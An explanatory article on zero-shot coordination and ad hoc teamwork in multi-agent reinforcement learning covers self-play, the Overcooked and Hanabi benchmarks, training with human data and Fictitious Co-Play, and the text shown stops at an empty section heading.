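# Zero-shot coordination with unfamiliar human partners and its safety implications

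## What zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork are

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, that works well with a partner it has never met. It is a topic in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, guided by a numerical reward. A related field, ad hoc teamwork, studies how an agent can join teammates it did not train with. Both are relevant to any machine that shares a task or a space with the public, since people meeting a robot for the first time took no part in its training.

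Two people walking towards each other along a narrow corridor face a simple coordination problem. They can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they end up face to face. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on a game of this form. In the version in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), two players choose between two options, and each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not.

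| | Second person keeps left | Second person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First person keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First person keeps right | 0 | 1 |

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Pedestrians also have conventions, which vary by place. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* reports that 81% of subjects in a corridor experiment in France moved to the right to avoid each other, and that people in Switzerland did so in more than 95% of trials in a virtual copy of the corridor. *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density Pedestrian Distributions* notes that people in Japan tend to avoid each other on the left.

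A robot that follows a different convention from the people around it can get in their way. In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) sent a robot down a test corridor 1.85 metres wide towards a person coming the other way. They programmed it always to move into the left lane, knowing that North American pedestrians usually keep right. In preliminary tests, the robot and the pedestrian passed within a metre of each other every time, which the researchers counted as a conflict. The researchers had also timed the robot's turn so late that people could hardly react to it, because they wanted to study signals rather than reflexes. The 100% conflict rate therefore illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often ordinary robots block people.

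A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. In the corridor example, "keep left" is a policy. The two walkers share a reward because they succeed or fail together, and a task with a shared reward is called fully cooperative. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward with a given partner or set of partners. Keeping left is the best response to a walker who keeps left, but it fails with one who keeps right.

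Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself as its partners or opponents. In the corridor, the two copies start by choosing sides at random, happen to match more often on one side, and settle on it. They then pass each other without colliding. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs with each other. These agents collide if one learned to go left and the other learned to go right. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe robots that learn by self-play to swerve one way or the other, and that crash half the time when they meet robots from other runs.

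### The formal model

Researchers usually write cooperative tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov decision process" means that the task unfolds in steps, and that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and on what the agents do now. "Partially observable" means that the agents may not see the whole state. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model by nine components, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ in the notation used here:

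- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution over the starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a contains one action from each agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take joint action a.
- R(s, a) is the reward. There is only one, and the whole team receives it.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
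- O(o | a, s′) is the probability that the agents observe o after joint action a has led to state s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

At each step all the agents act at once. Agent i has only its own history hᵢ, the record of what it has done and observed so far, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each history. For two agents, the value of a pair of policies is the total reward they can expect together:

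J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Self-play searches for the pair that maximises J. When several pairs reach the same maximum, the one a training run finds depends on chance. Suppose run A yields the pair (π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴬ) and run B yields (π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴮ). The cross-play score is J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ), averaged over many such pairings. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a common measure, along with a harder variant, inter-algorithm cross-play, in which the partner is trained with a different method.

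The corridor is a Dec-POMDP with one state, two actions and a horizon of one step. If the agent keeps left with probability p and its partner keeps left with probability q, then

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When q = ½, this equals ½ for any p, so no policy helps with a partner who is equally likely to take either side. To do better, the agent needs some knowledge of the partner, an option with no mirror image (such as stopping to let the other person pass), or more time steps in which to watch and adjust.

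Partial observation makes cooperative tasks far harder to solve. Amato shows this by counting the policies a brute-force search would have to try for two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, over a horizon of five steps. Each agent can face 31 observation histories, so it has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion, and the pair has roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. In the worst case, solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time.

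If every agent can see the full state, the problem reduces to a multi-agent Markov decision process. A designer can then compute one plan for the whole team and have each agent carry out its part. This works only if all the agents have the same plan. The two walkers can see the whole corridor and still block each other, so agents need a convention even with full observation.

### Ad hoc teamwork and the two senses of zero-shot coordination

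Ad hoc teamwork is the older of the two research problems. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced it with the example of a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help. They have the same goal but no common language, and none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. The paper challenged the field to build a single agent that could cope in that position, and it proposed a test for comparing two candidates. An evaluator draws a task from a domain and a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, replaces a random member with the first candidate, and records the team's score. The evaluator does the same with the second candidate, then repeats the process over many tasks and teams. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, though only for that task domain and that pool.

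The agent may learn during the task, and is usually expected to. Stone and colleagues write that if a teammate follows a fixed strategy, the agent should learn that strategy and play the best response to it, and that the analysis quickly becomes intricate if the teammate is adapting too. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and everyone pursues a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims, provided these do not conflict with the common one.

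*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, as a problem for the designers of agents. Suppose that several firms build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody has foreseen. The firms cannot agree in advance on what the cars will do in each situation, but they can agree on a learning rule, a procedure that takes in a task and returns policies. The problem is which rule to choose. Each agent trains separately and then meets its partner with a fixed policy. It receives no recordings of the partner's behaviour, but unlike an agent in ad hoc teamwork, it can assume that the partner's designer was solving the same problem.

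How much the designers may share is hard to define. Hu and colleagues let them agree on the algorithm but not on names for actions, observations or states. Treutlein and colleagues formalized that condition and found that designers can satisfy it by agreeing on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties between equally good policies, which is the kind of prior arrangement the problem was meant to exclude. They proposed instead that designers may share high-level ideas but no random seeds, parameters or code, and conceded that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. The problem also assumes that both sides know they face the same task, described in the same way. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) argues that this may be unrealistic for agents that really are strangers.

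Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork assume different partners, so a policy that is good for one can be bad for the other. In one example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and different runs settle on different ones. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent expecting such partners can do no better than pick among the nine at random, which scores about 0.11 on average. Two agents built for strict zero-shot coordination both pull the tenth lever, the only one they can single out without an agreement, and score 0.9. With a self-play partner, that lever would score nothing.

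Researchers disagree about how the two problems relate. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, because their agents need to work only with partners built for the same setting. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents ad hoc teamwork as the broader problem and the natural next step.

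Many researchers now use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, for any agent that works with unfamiliar partners, including people, at the first meeting. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that the original formulation required partners trained by the same algorithm, that later work included partners trained by other algorithms and then human players, and that this wider definition comes close to ad hoc teamwork. Studies with human partners almost have to use the broader sense, because nobody trains a person by an agreed learning rule.

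The value of a result depends on which sense of zero-shot coordination is meant. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) observes that an agent can do very well at strict zero-shot coordination and still fail with partners who rely on specialised conventions, as people in corridors do. Hu and colleagues defend cross-play as an easy first check because agents that cannot cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with people. The check is much more useful for identifying agents to distrust than for showing which ones to trust.

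### Why self-play succeeds in Go and can fail in cooperation

Self-play produced programs that beat the best human Go players without ever practising against them. The same method does not necessarily produce good partners, because cooperative games are structured differently from competitive games like Go.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Training aims for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Such a game may have many equilibria, but Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that they are interchangeable: a player can follow its part of one while the opponent follows its part of another, and neither does worse. Any equilibrium policy therefore guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. The corridor also has two equally good equilibria, but there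 the players do badly if they follow different ones.

The contrast fits in two inequalities. Let π* be the agent's policy after successful self-play and σ* the policy that training gave the other player. In a zero-sum game σ* holds the agent's payoff V as low as possible, so for any other policy σ that a real opponent might follow,

V(π*, σ) ≥ V(π*, σ*).

In a cooperative task σ* makes the shared payoff J as high as possible, so the sign turns round:

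J(π*, σ) ≤ J(π*, σ*).

A partner who departs from the trained behaviour can only worsen the agent's result or leave it unchanged, whereas an opponent's departure can never worsen it.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the point with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves first and a human second. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst case. It avoids the left branch, where good play by the human would hurt it, and goes right, where it would still get 3 if the human played well. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left because that branch leads to the best outcome for both, worth 8, if the human does their part. The human makes the other move, and the payoff is 1, the worst in the tree.

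Self-play can go wrong with people because they may play less well than the copies the agent trained with, or equally well but differently. In the trees, the human makes a mistake. In the corridor, a person who keeps right makes no mistake, but a robot that keeps left still blocks them. Such differences can be hard to understand. Carroll and colleagues report that in the card game Hanabi, agents trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human would guess.

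Some apparent counterexamples come from the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, where mixed teams of people and agents trained by methods like self-play have performed well. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these teams succeeded because of the agents' individual skill rather than coordination with their human teammates. A test of coordination therefore needs a task in which individual skill is not enough for the team to do well.

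### The Overcooked kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built such a task for their experiments on training with human data by simplifying the commercial cooking video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen and move on a grid of tiles. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with the tile in front, which picks something up or puts it down depending on what is there. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes, so time is the only limited resource. Both players see the whole kitchen, so the task is a multi-agent Markov decision process with no hidden information.

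The game has five standard layouts:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the players easily bump into each other. The difficulty lies in movement.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a position better suited to one part of the work, such as filling pots or delivering soup. The difficulty lies in dividing the labour.
- Coordination Ring has the players travelling between opposite corners. Two players who circle in opposite directions meet head on, as in the corridor.
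- Forced Coordination prevents either player from serving a soup alone, so each depends on what the other passes across. Collisions are no longer an issue.
- Counter Circuit rewards a plan that is not obvious at first: handing onions over the counter to the pot instead of carrying them all the way round.

One situation on Asymmetric Advantages shows how coordination can fail. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The efficient plan is for the human to fetch the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but a person in that position will quite likely reach for a dish. An agent whose policy assumes the efficient plan keeps heading for its own dishes, so both players do the same job and the pot stays short of an onion.

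### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. It is difficult because some information is hidden from each player. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in games with four or five. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

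On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint names a colour or a number, points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand, and uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A player may play a card without knowing what it is. If the card comes next in its colour, it joins that colour's stack, and completing a stack also recovers a token. If it does not fit, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life; otherwise, it ends after someone draws the final card and each player takes one last turn. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

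Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams make up the shortfall by inferring extra information from each other's choices. If a teammate uses a scarce hint token to point out one red card, the most likely reason is that the card can be played now. Even beginners make this inference in their first game. Experienced groups add much more elaborate agreements, which work only among players who know them.

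Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules, under which a team that loses its third life scores zero. Hu and colleagues let the team keep its points, which they consider fairer when the partners are strangers. Procedures also differ. Bard and colleagues recommend giving the agent ten recorded games of its unfamiliar teammates before it joins them. Strict zero-shot coordination would not allow this, since the agent would have seen its partners' conventions before playing with them.

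## The case for training with data on people

People move more slowly than a trained program, make mistakes, and have habits that nobody could work out from the rules of a task, so they are neither perfect players nor copies of the agent. The case for human data is that designers have to observe what people do and train the agent to work well with it.

More computing power does not remove the need to observe people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a complex task may have any number of conventions, of which people use only a few, so self-play does not guarantee good results with people in such a task, even with unlimited computing power. In their example, an agent that learned to communicate in self-play would almost certainly not end up using English.

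In the corridor, a single statistic about people is enough to choose a side. If people passed a robot the way the subjects of the French experiment passed each other, a robot that kept right would pass 81% of them without being blocked, and one that had learned in self-play to keep left would pass 19%. Both robots score perfectly with their own copies, so their training scores don't show this difference.

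### Training a best response to a cloned player

Carroll and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure and tested it in the Overcooked kitchen. It starts with behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to copy recorded human actions by supervised learning. If the recordings D consist of situations s and the actions a that people took in them, the clone π̂ is the policy that minimises

L(π̂) = − Σ log π̂(a | s), summed over all pairs (s, a) in D.

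The loss is small when the clone assigns high probability to the actions people took. The loss doesn't depend on reward, so the clone copies people's mistakes as well as their good moves.

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 time steps. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. That left between 12 and 17 games for each layout, or about 18,000 time steps. They split each layout's games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other, which the agent never played with during training, served as the human proxy, a model that stands in for real people in a test.

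Because there were so few games, the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-chosen features, such as the player's position relative to the nearest onion, instead of the raw kitchen grid. The clones still sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone take a random action after three time steps in the same position. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person on the first three layouts, but significantly worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

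The next step was to train a best response. The researchers fixed the clone's policy and treated it as part of the kitchen. If b stands for the partner's action, the probability that the agent's own action a moves the world from s to s′ becomes

T̂(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π̂(b | s) T(s, (a, b), s′).

Only one decision-maker is left, so the task is an ordinary Markov decision process that standard reinforcement learning can handle. On most layouts, however, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never became good players, because they could earn reward by letting the clone do the work. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. They skipped the self-play phase on Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

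In simulation, each agent then played with the human proxy for 400 time steps. Self-play agents scored far less than they had with their own copies, and struggled to match a clone playing with the same proxy. Agents from population-based training, which trains three agents together and replaces the worst with altered copies of better ones, did no better. The agent trained as a best response to the clone clearly outscored both. The proxy's weak play does not fully explain the self-play agents' low scores, because an agent trained with the proxy itself scored far more with the same partner.

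The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with only one of the three agents. An analysis of variance found that average reward differed between the agents by more than chance would explain (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It scored higher than both on three layouts and about the same as the better of the two on the other two layouts. In some cases, people scored significantly more with this agent than pairs of people did.

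The result depends partly on which games are included. After inspecting the recordings, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which the person did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent by getting in its way. When they restored those games, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Later work strengthens the finding. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested 114 people and also found that a clone-trained agent outscored self-play (p < .001), although their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, beat both.

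### Why the effect was weaker with people

The advantage over self-play was smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup right and then down, even when a person was standing in the top right corner and going down and then right would have avoided them. People learned this and stayed out of its way. The proxy could not learn in this way, so the agent's rigid habits lowered the score more in games with the proxy.

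The guess is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The training clone and the proxy came from the same pool of players and the same learning method, so the clone was probably a better model of the proxy than of a real person. The agents also differed, because Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the user study and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study with people. The gap between the two tests is therefore not a reliable measure of how much people adapt.

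The researchers also used the recordings to speculate about how self-play agents fail. In Coordination Ring, for each part of the task, a self-play agent usually moved in a way that suited a partner going clockwise or one going anticlockwise, but not both. People had no such preference, and the agent kept colliding with them until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. When the person decided to fill the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for a delivery from the top pot that did not come.

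The agent trained with the clone used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. The clones also predicted people's moves in the recorded games reasonably well, whereas the self-play policies were often confident and wrong. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the clone helped only because its randomness exposed the agent to more situations.

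### Keeping a reward-seeking policy close to human play

The quality of a best response depends on the clone it is trained with. The clone's behaviour is undefined in situations that the recordings do not cover, and reinforcement learning may exploit it there. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, warn that the resulting strategies can confuse real people, who may then stop playing as they usually do or give up. In their Hanabi experiments, two copies of a clone averaged 19.72 points, while a plain best response averaged 23.19 with the same clone. The researchers interpret such a high score with a mediocre partner as a sign that the agent may have overfitted to the clone's flaws.

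Human data can also restrain the agent directly. The designer trains an imitation policy τ, called the anchor, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when its own policy π moves away from τ. In the form that Bakhtin and colleagues use, the agent maximises

ũ(π) = u(π) − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is the ordinary expected reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

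D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

It equals zero when the two policies are identical. For a single decision in which action a has estimated value Q(a), the policy that maximises ũ is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp[Q(a) / λ].

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer action is worth one point more. With λ = 10, the agent chooses the rarer action 11% of the time, about as often as people do. With λ = 1, it chooses that action 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time. If both actions have the same value, the agent chooses each as often as people do for any λ. The penalty therefore has the most influence when the agent chooses between equally good conventions, which is where self-play is most arbitrary.

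An early test of training with human data used the card game Hanabi. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. The agent described in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) won with an average of 16.5 points, about 4 more than the previous champion.

Hu and colleagues added the penalty a year later. They trained a clone on most of a set of about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, and used it as the anchor in a procedure with three steps:

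1. They ran a search algorithm with several values of λ to generate games by human-like players of different skill levels, and trained a better human model on those games.
2. They trained a best response to this model, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone.
3. During play, the agent simulated the consequences of each possible move, so as to avoid serious blunders in situations its training had not covered.

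In the first of their two experiments with people, 56 testers of mixed ability each played with three partners without knowing which was which. They scored an average of 14.5 with a human expert, 16.7 with a plain best response to the clone and 17.2 with the penalised agent. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the results do not show which agent was better, and they are weak evidence that either was better than a human expert. The 14 testers who were experts themselves did best with a human expert, scoring 23.1 against 19.3 with the penalised agent.

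In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the penalised agent and 21.2 with the plain best response (p = .097), and reached the maximum of 25 in 32% and 23% of games respectively (p = .058). Both differences favour the penalised agent, but neither is significant at the .05 level.

Bakhtin and colleagues applied the penalty to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit may support another player's unit in attack or defence. Winning is almost impossible without cooperation, even in the "no-press" version, where players cannot talk. During training, the researchers drew λ at random for each player, so the agent trained with players ranging from close imitators of people to strong optimisers. The finished agent,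 Diplodocus, used a small λ to choose its own moves but predicted that others would play more like people.

Four agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had seven anonymous players, one agent and six people, so an equal share of the points would be about 14%.

| Agent | How it used human data | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
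| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with larger values of λ in training | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with a wider range of λ in training | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to a clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None (self-play) | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The tournament shows a large gap between self-play and the three other agents, and a smaller one between Diplodocus and the best response. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone does not clearly separate the latter two. In a larger set of games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% against 18% for the best response, with standard errors of about 1 point. Diplomacy also rewards individual strength, so a high score does not measure cooperation alone. The opinions of three expert players, who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, are more directly relevant.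 Each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

The Diplomacy work also showed that starting from human data is not enough, and that the penalty has to stay in place throughout training. One agent began as a clone and then trained by self-play without a penalty. Like DORA, it moved away from human play during training.

### Clones in unfamiliar situations

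A clone learns only from situations that people reached. A small error can put it in a situation missing from its data, where it is more likely to make another. *CooT* (2025) describes how such mistakes compound over time, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp produces observations it has never seen. If errors were independent, even a clone with a 1% chance of an error at each step would have less than a 2% chance of finishing a 400-step game of Overcooked without an error.

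More data does not necessarily solve this. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained clones of human Hanabi players on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. Playing with copies of themselves, the clones still scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. Further training with reinforcement learning and a divergence penalty cut the zero scores to at most 0.34% of games, but made the models somewhat less realistic. The improved two-player models predicted the next human move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones did.

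Another remedy is to collect human data in situations where the clone goes wrong. *Physical AI* describes methods in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the learned policy reaches by itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest a version for partners that involves recording people playing with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating the process. Both methods address the cause of the problem, but they need people's time throughout development.

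An agent can also fail because its partner model is slightly wrong. Carroll and colleagues built a planner, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions given a prediction of what its partner will do. On the two layouts where the computation was feasible, the planner did well when it used the proxy itself as its partner model. When it used the other clone as its model but played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward. Both clones came from the same pool of players, so a fairly good model of people was not good enough for this planner.

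Agents in the planning tests got stuck in loops partly because Carroll and colleagues made them all deterministic to keep the search manageable, so no random move could break the loop. The agent trained by reinforcement learning had practised with a partner that varied its actions, and it worked well with the proxy despite learning from the same imperfect clone. A designer who uses a human model therefore needs to reduce the model's errors and also make the agent tolerant of them.

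### Partners who adapt

The clones in Overcooked had no memory and did not learn during a game, so an agent trained with them cannot learn that a person will come to understand its habits, or plan to make use of that. This matters because people adapt to their partners fairly reliably. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) reports a coordination game in which people were the only group whose success rate rose consistently over the game with all five types of partner. The language models and computer-using agents in the study adapted less consistently. None of them was a behavioural clone, so the study supports the claim about people more than the criticism of clones.

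One reply is to give the clone a memory. Dizdarević and colleagues used a network that takes in the whole history of the game, including the partner's actions, so an unexpected move changes how the clone plays afterwards. *CooT* argues that a clone with memory still carries nothing over from earlier games with the same partner. Even with a memory, a clone can copy only the kinds of adaptation in its recordings. Games between two people show how people adjust to each other, which may differ from how they adjust to a machine.

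A related weakness is that a single clone blends many people into one. To address this, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a model with a hidden variable that represents a player's style and skill. Drawing a new value of this variable for each game gives the agent a different simulated partner. In tests with 80 people on two layouts, replacing the clone with such a model, trained on the same human games, improved scores on only one layout.

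### The cost of data for each task

Clones also tie the agent to the tasks in the recordings. Carroll and colleagues trained separate clones for each kitchen layout. When researchers added four layouts for *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), they had to collect 28 to 31 more games between people for each one. Hanabi required far more games, and Hu and colleagues name the need for large amounts of data as the main limitation of their method. Strouse and colleagues add that collecting human data may raise privacy concerns.

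How much human data an agent needs depends on the game. Dizdarević and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with human proxies built from their full set of recordings. A best response to a clone trained on only 1,858 games averaged 19.41 points, and one based on the full set averaged 22.59. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored 21.04, so the best response beat it only with the full set. The comparison favors the full-set agent, because its training clone and the proxies learned from the same games. With the small set, self-play with a penalty for diverging from the clone averaged 12.76, so the penalty does not make up for a poor clone.

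Some methods need less data on people. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) assume that people pursue the task's reward imperfectly but consistently. Their model starts with a probability distribution over whole human policies and updates it as it observes a person's actions during a single game. They report that it predicts people's behavior and supports collaboration as well as imitation-based models do, with far less data.

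Liang and colleagues first trained their partner model on a large supply of simulated games, then shifted it towards a small set of recorded human games. In their study with people, their agent beat the strongest existing methods by 60% on Counter Circuit and by 43% on a harder kitchen with two kinds of soup. On the harder kitchen, the strongest existing method was the plain best response to a clone, which did better than all the agents trained only with simulated partners.

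Agents that need no recordings and can work in kitchens they have never seen are a more direct challenge. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with many simulated partners across computer-generated kitchens, excluding the five standard layouts. They paired it with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where it outscored five other methods. The five did not include a best response to a clone, so the study does not settle whether human data would still give an advantage on a familiar layout.

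## The case for training with many different partners

A designer who can simulate enough kinds of partner may not need recordings of people. People differ from a self-play agent's copies largely in their conventions and skill, and simulated partners can vary in both. An agent that must do well with all of them cannot rely on a single convention. It has to notice what its partner is doing and adapt, and it can then treat a person as another unfamiliar partner.

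If P is the partner population, training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward across it:

maximise (1/|P|) Σ J(π, σ), summed over all partners σ in P.

Training with varied partners helps only if the agent can see what its partner is doing in time to respond, as the corridor example shows. When partners are split evenly between the two sides and both walkers choose at the same moment, no policy gets past more than half the time on average. If the partner instead chooses one step before they meet, an agent that ignores that choice still gets past only half the time, while one that waits and takes the matching side always does. An agent trained with copies that all keep left gains nothing by looking during training, because it never meets a partner who keeps right.

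### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues turned this idea into a simple method, Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights.
2. Save copies of each agent during training and keep three: the untrained network, the copy that earns closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent.
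3. Freeze all 96 policies, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent as a best response to the whole pool, drawing a partner at random for each game.

Training runs with different seeds settle on different solutions, so their agents follow different conventions. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their own pool, where some agents set off clockwise from a corner of Coordination Ring and others went anticlockwise from the same corner. Partners saved at different stages of training have different levels of skill, and saving them requires no extra training because every run passes through those stages anyway. Freezing the partners stops them from adjusting to the new agent, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

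The partners also need to train separately. Strouse and colleagues compared their method with population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairings. Each agent scores higher by playing the way the others do, so their styles tend to become alike, and the result is similar to self-play.

To find out what the stages contribute, the researchers trained another agent with only the finished partners. They also tried replacing the stages with partners whose networks differed in size and memory. The table gives average deliveries per game across five kitchens.

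| Test partner | Full pool | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents, which act at random | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The collapse with untrained partners is unsurprising, since only the full pool included untrained agents. The fall with the human proxy is more informative, because neither pool contained a model of a person. A likely reason is that people stand still much of the time, which skilled self-play agents rarely do. An agent trained only with skilled partners therefore has little practice with someone who is slow or in the way.

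The number of partners mattered less. When paired with the human proxy, the agent made 8.4 deliveries after training with 4 self-play partners and earlier versions of those partners, 10.6 with 32, and 10.8 with 128.

The 114 people in Strouse and colleagues' study each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. The Fictitious Co-Play agent outscored the self-play, population-play and clone-trained agents (p < .001 for each). After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent over all the others, though only narrowly over the clone-trained one (p = .047).

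The recordings suggest why the Fictitious Co-Play agent did well. In kitchens with two pots, the researchers measured how unevenly each player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. The agent scored 0.11 and people scored 0.14, while all the other agents strongly preferred one pot. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it and its partners blocked each other less often. One participant noticed that some partners went around people, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved".

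The study is good evidence that varied partners are better than copies, but weaker evidence against human data, because the clone was trained on very little of it. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the clone that served as a training partner, so it had less than half as much data per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues' clones.

### Making partners differ on purpose

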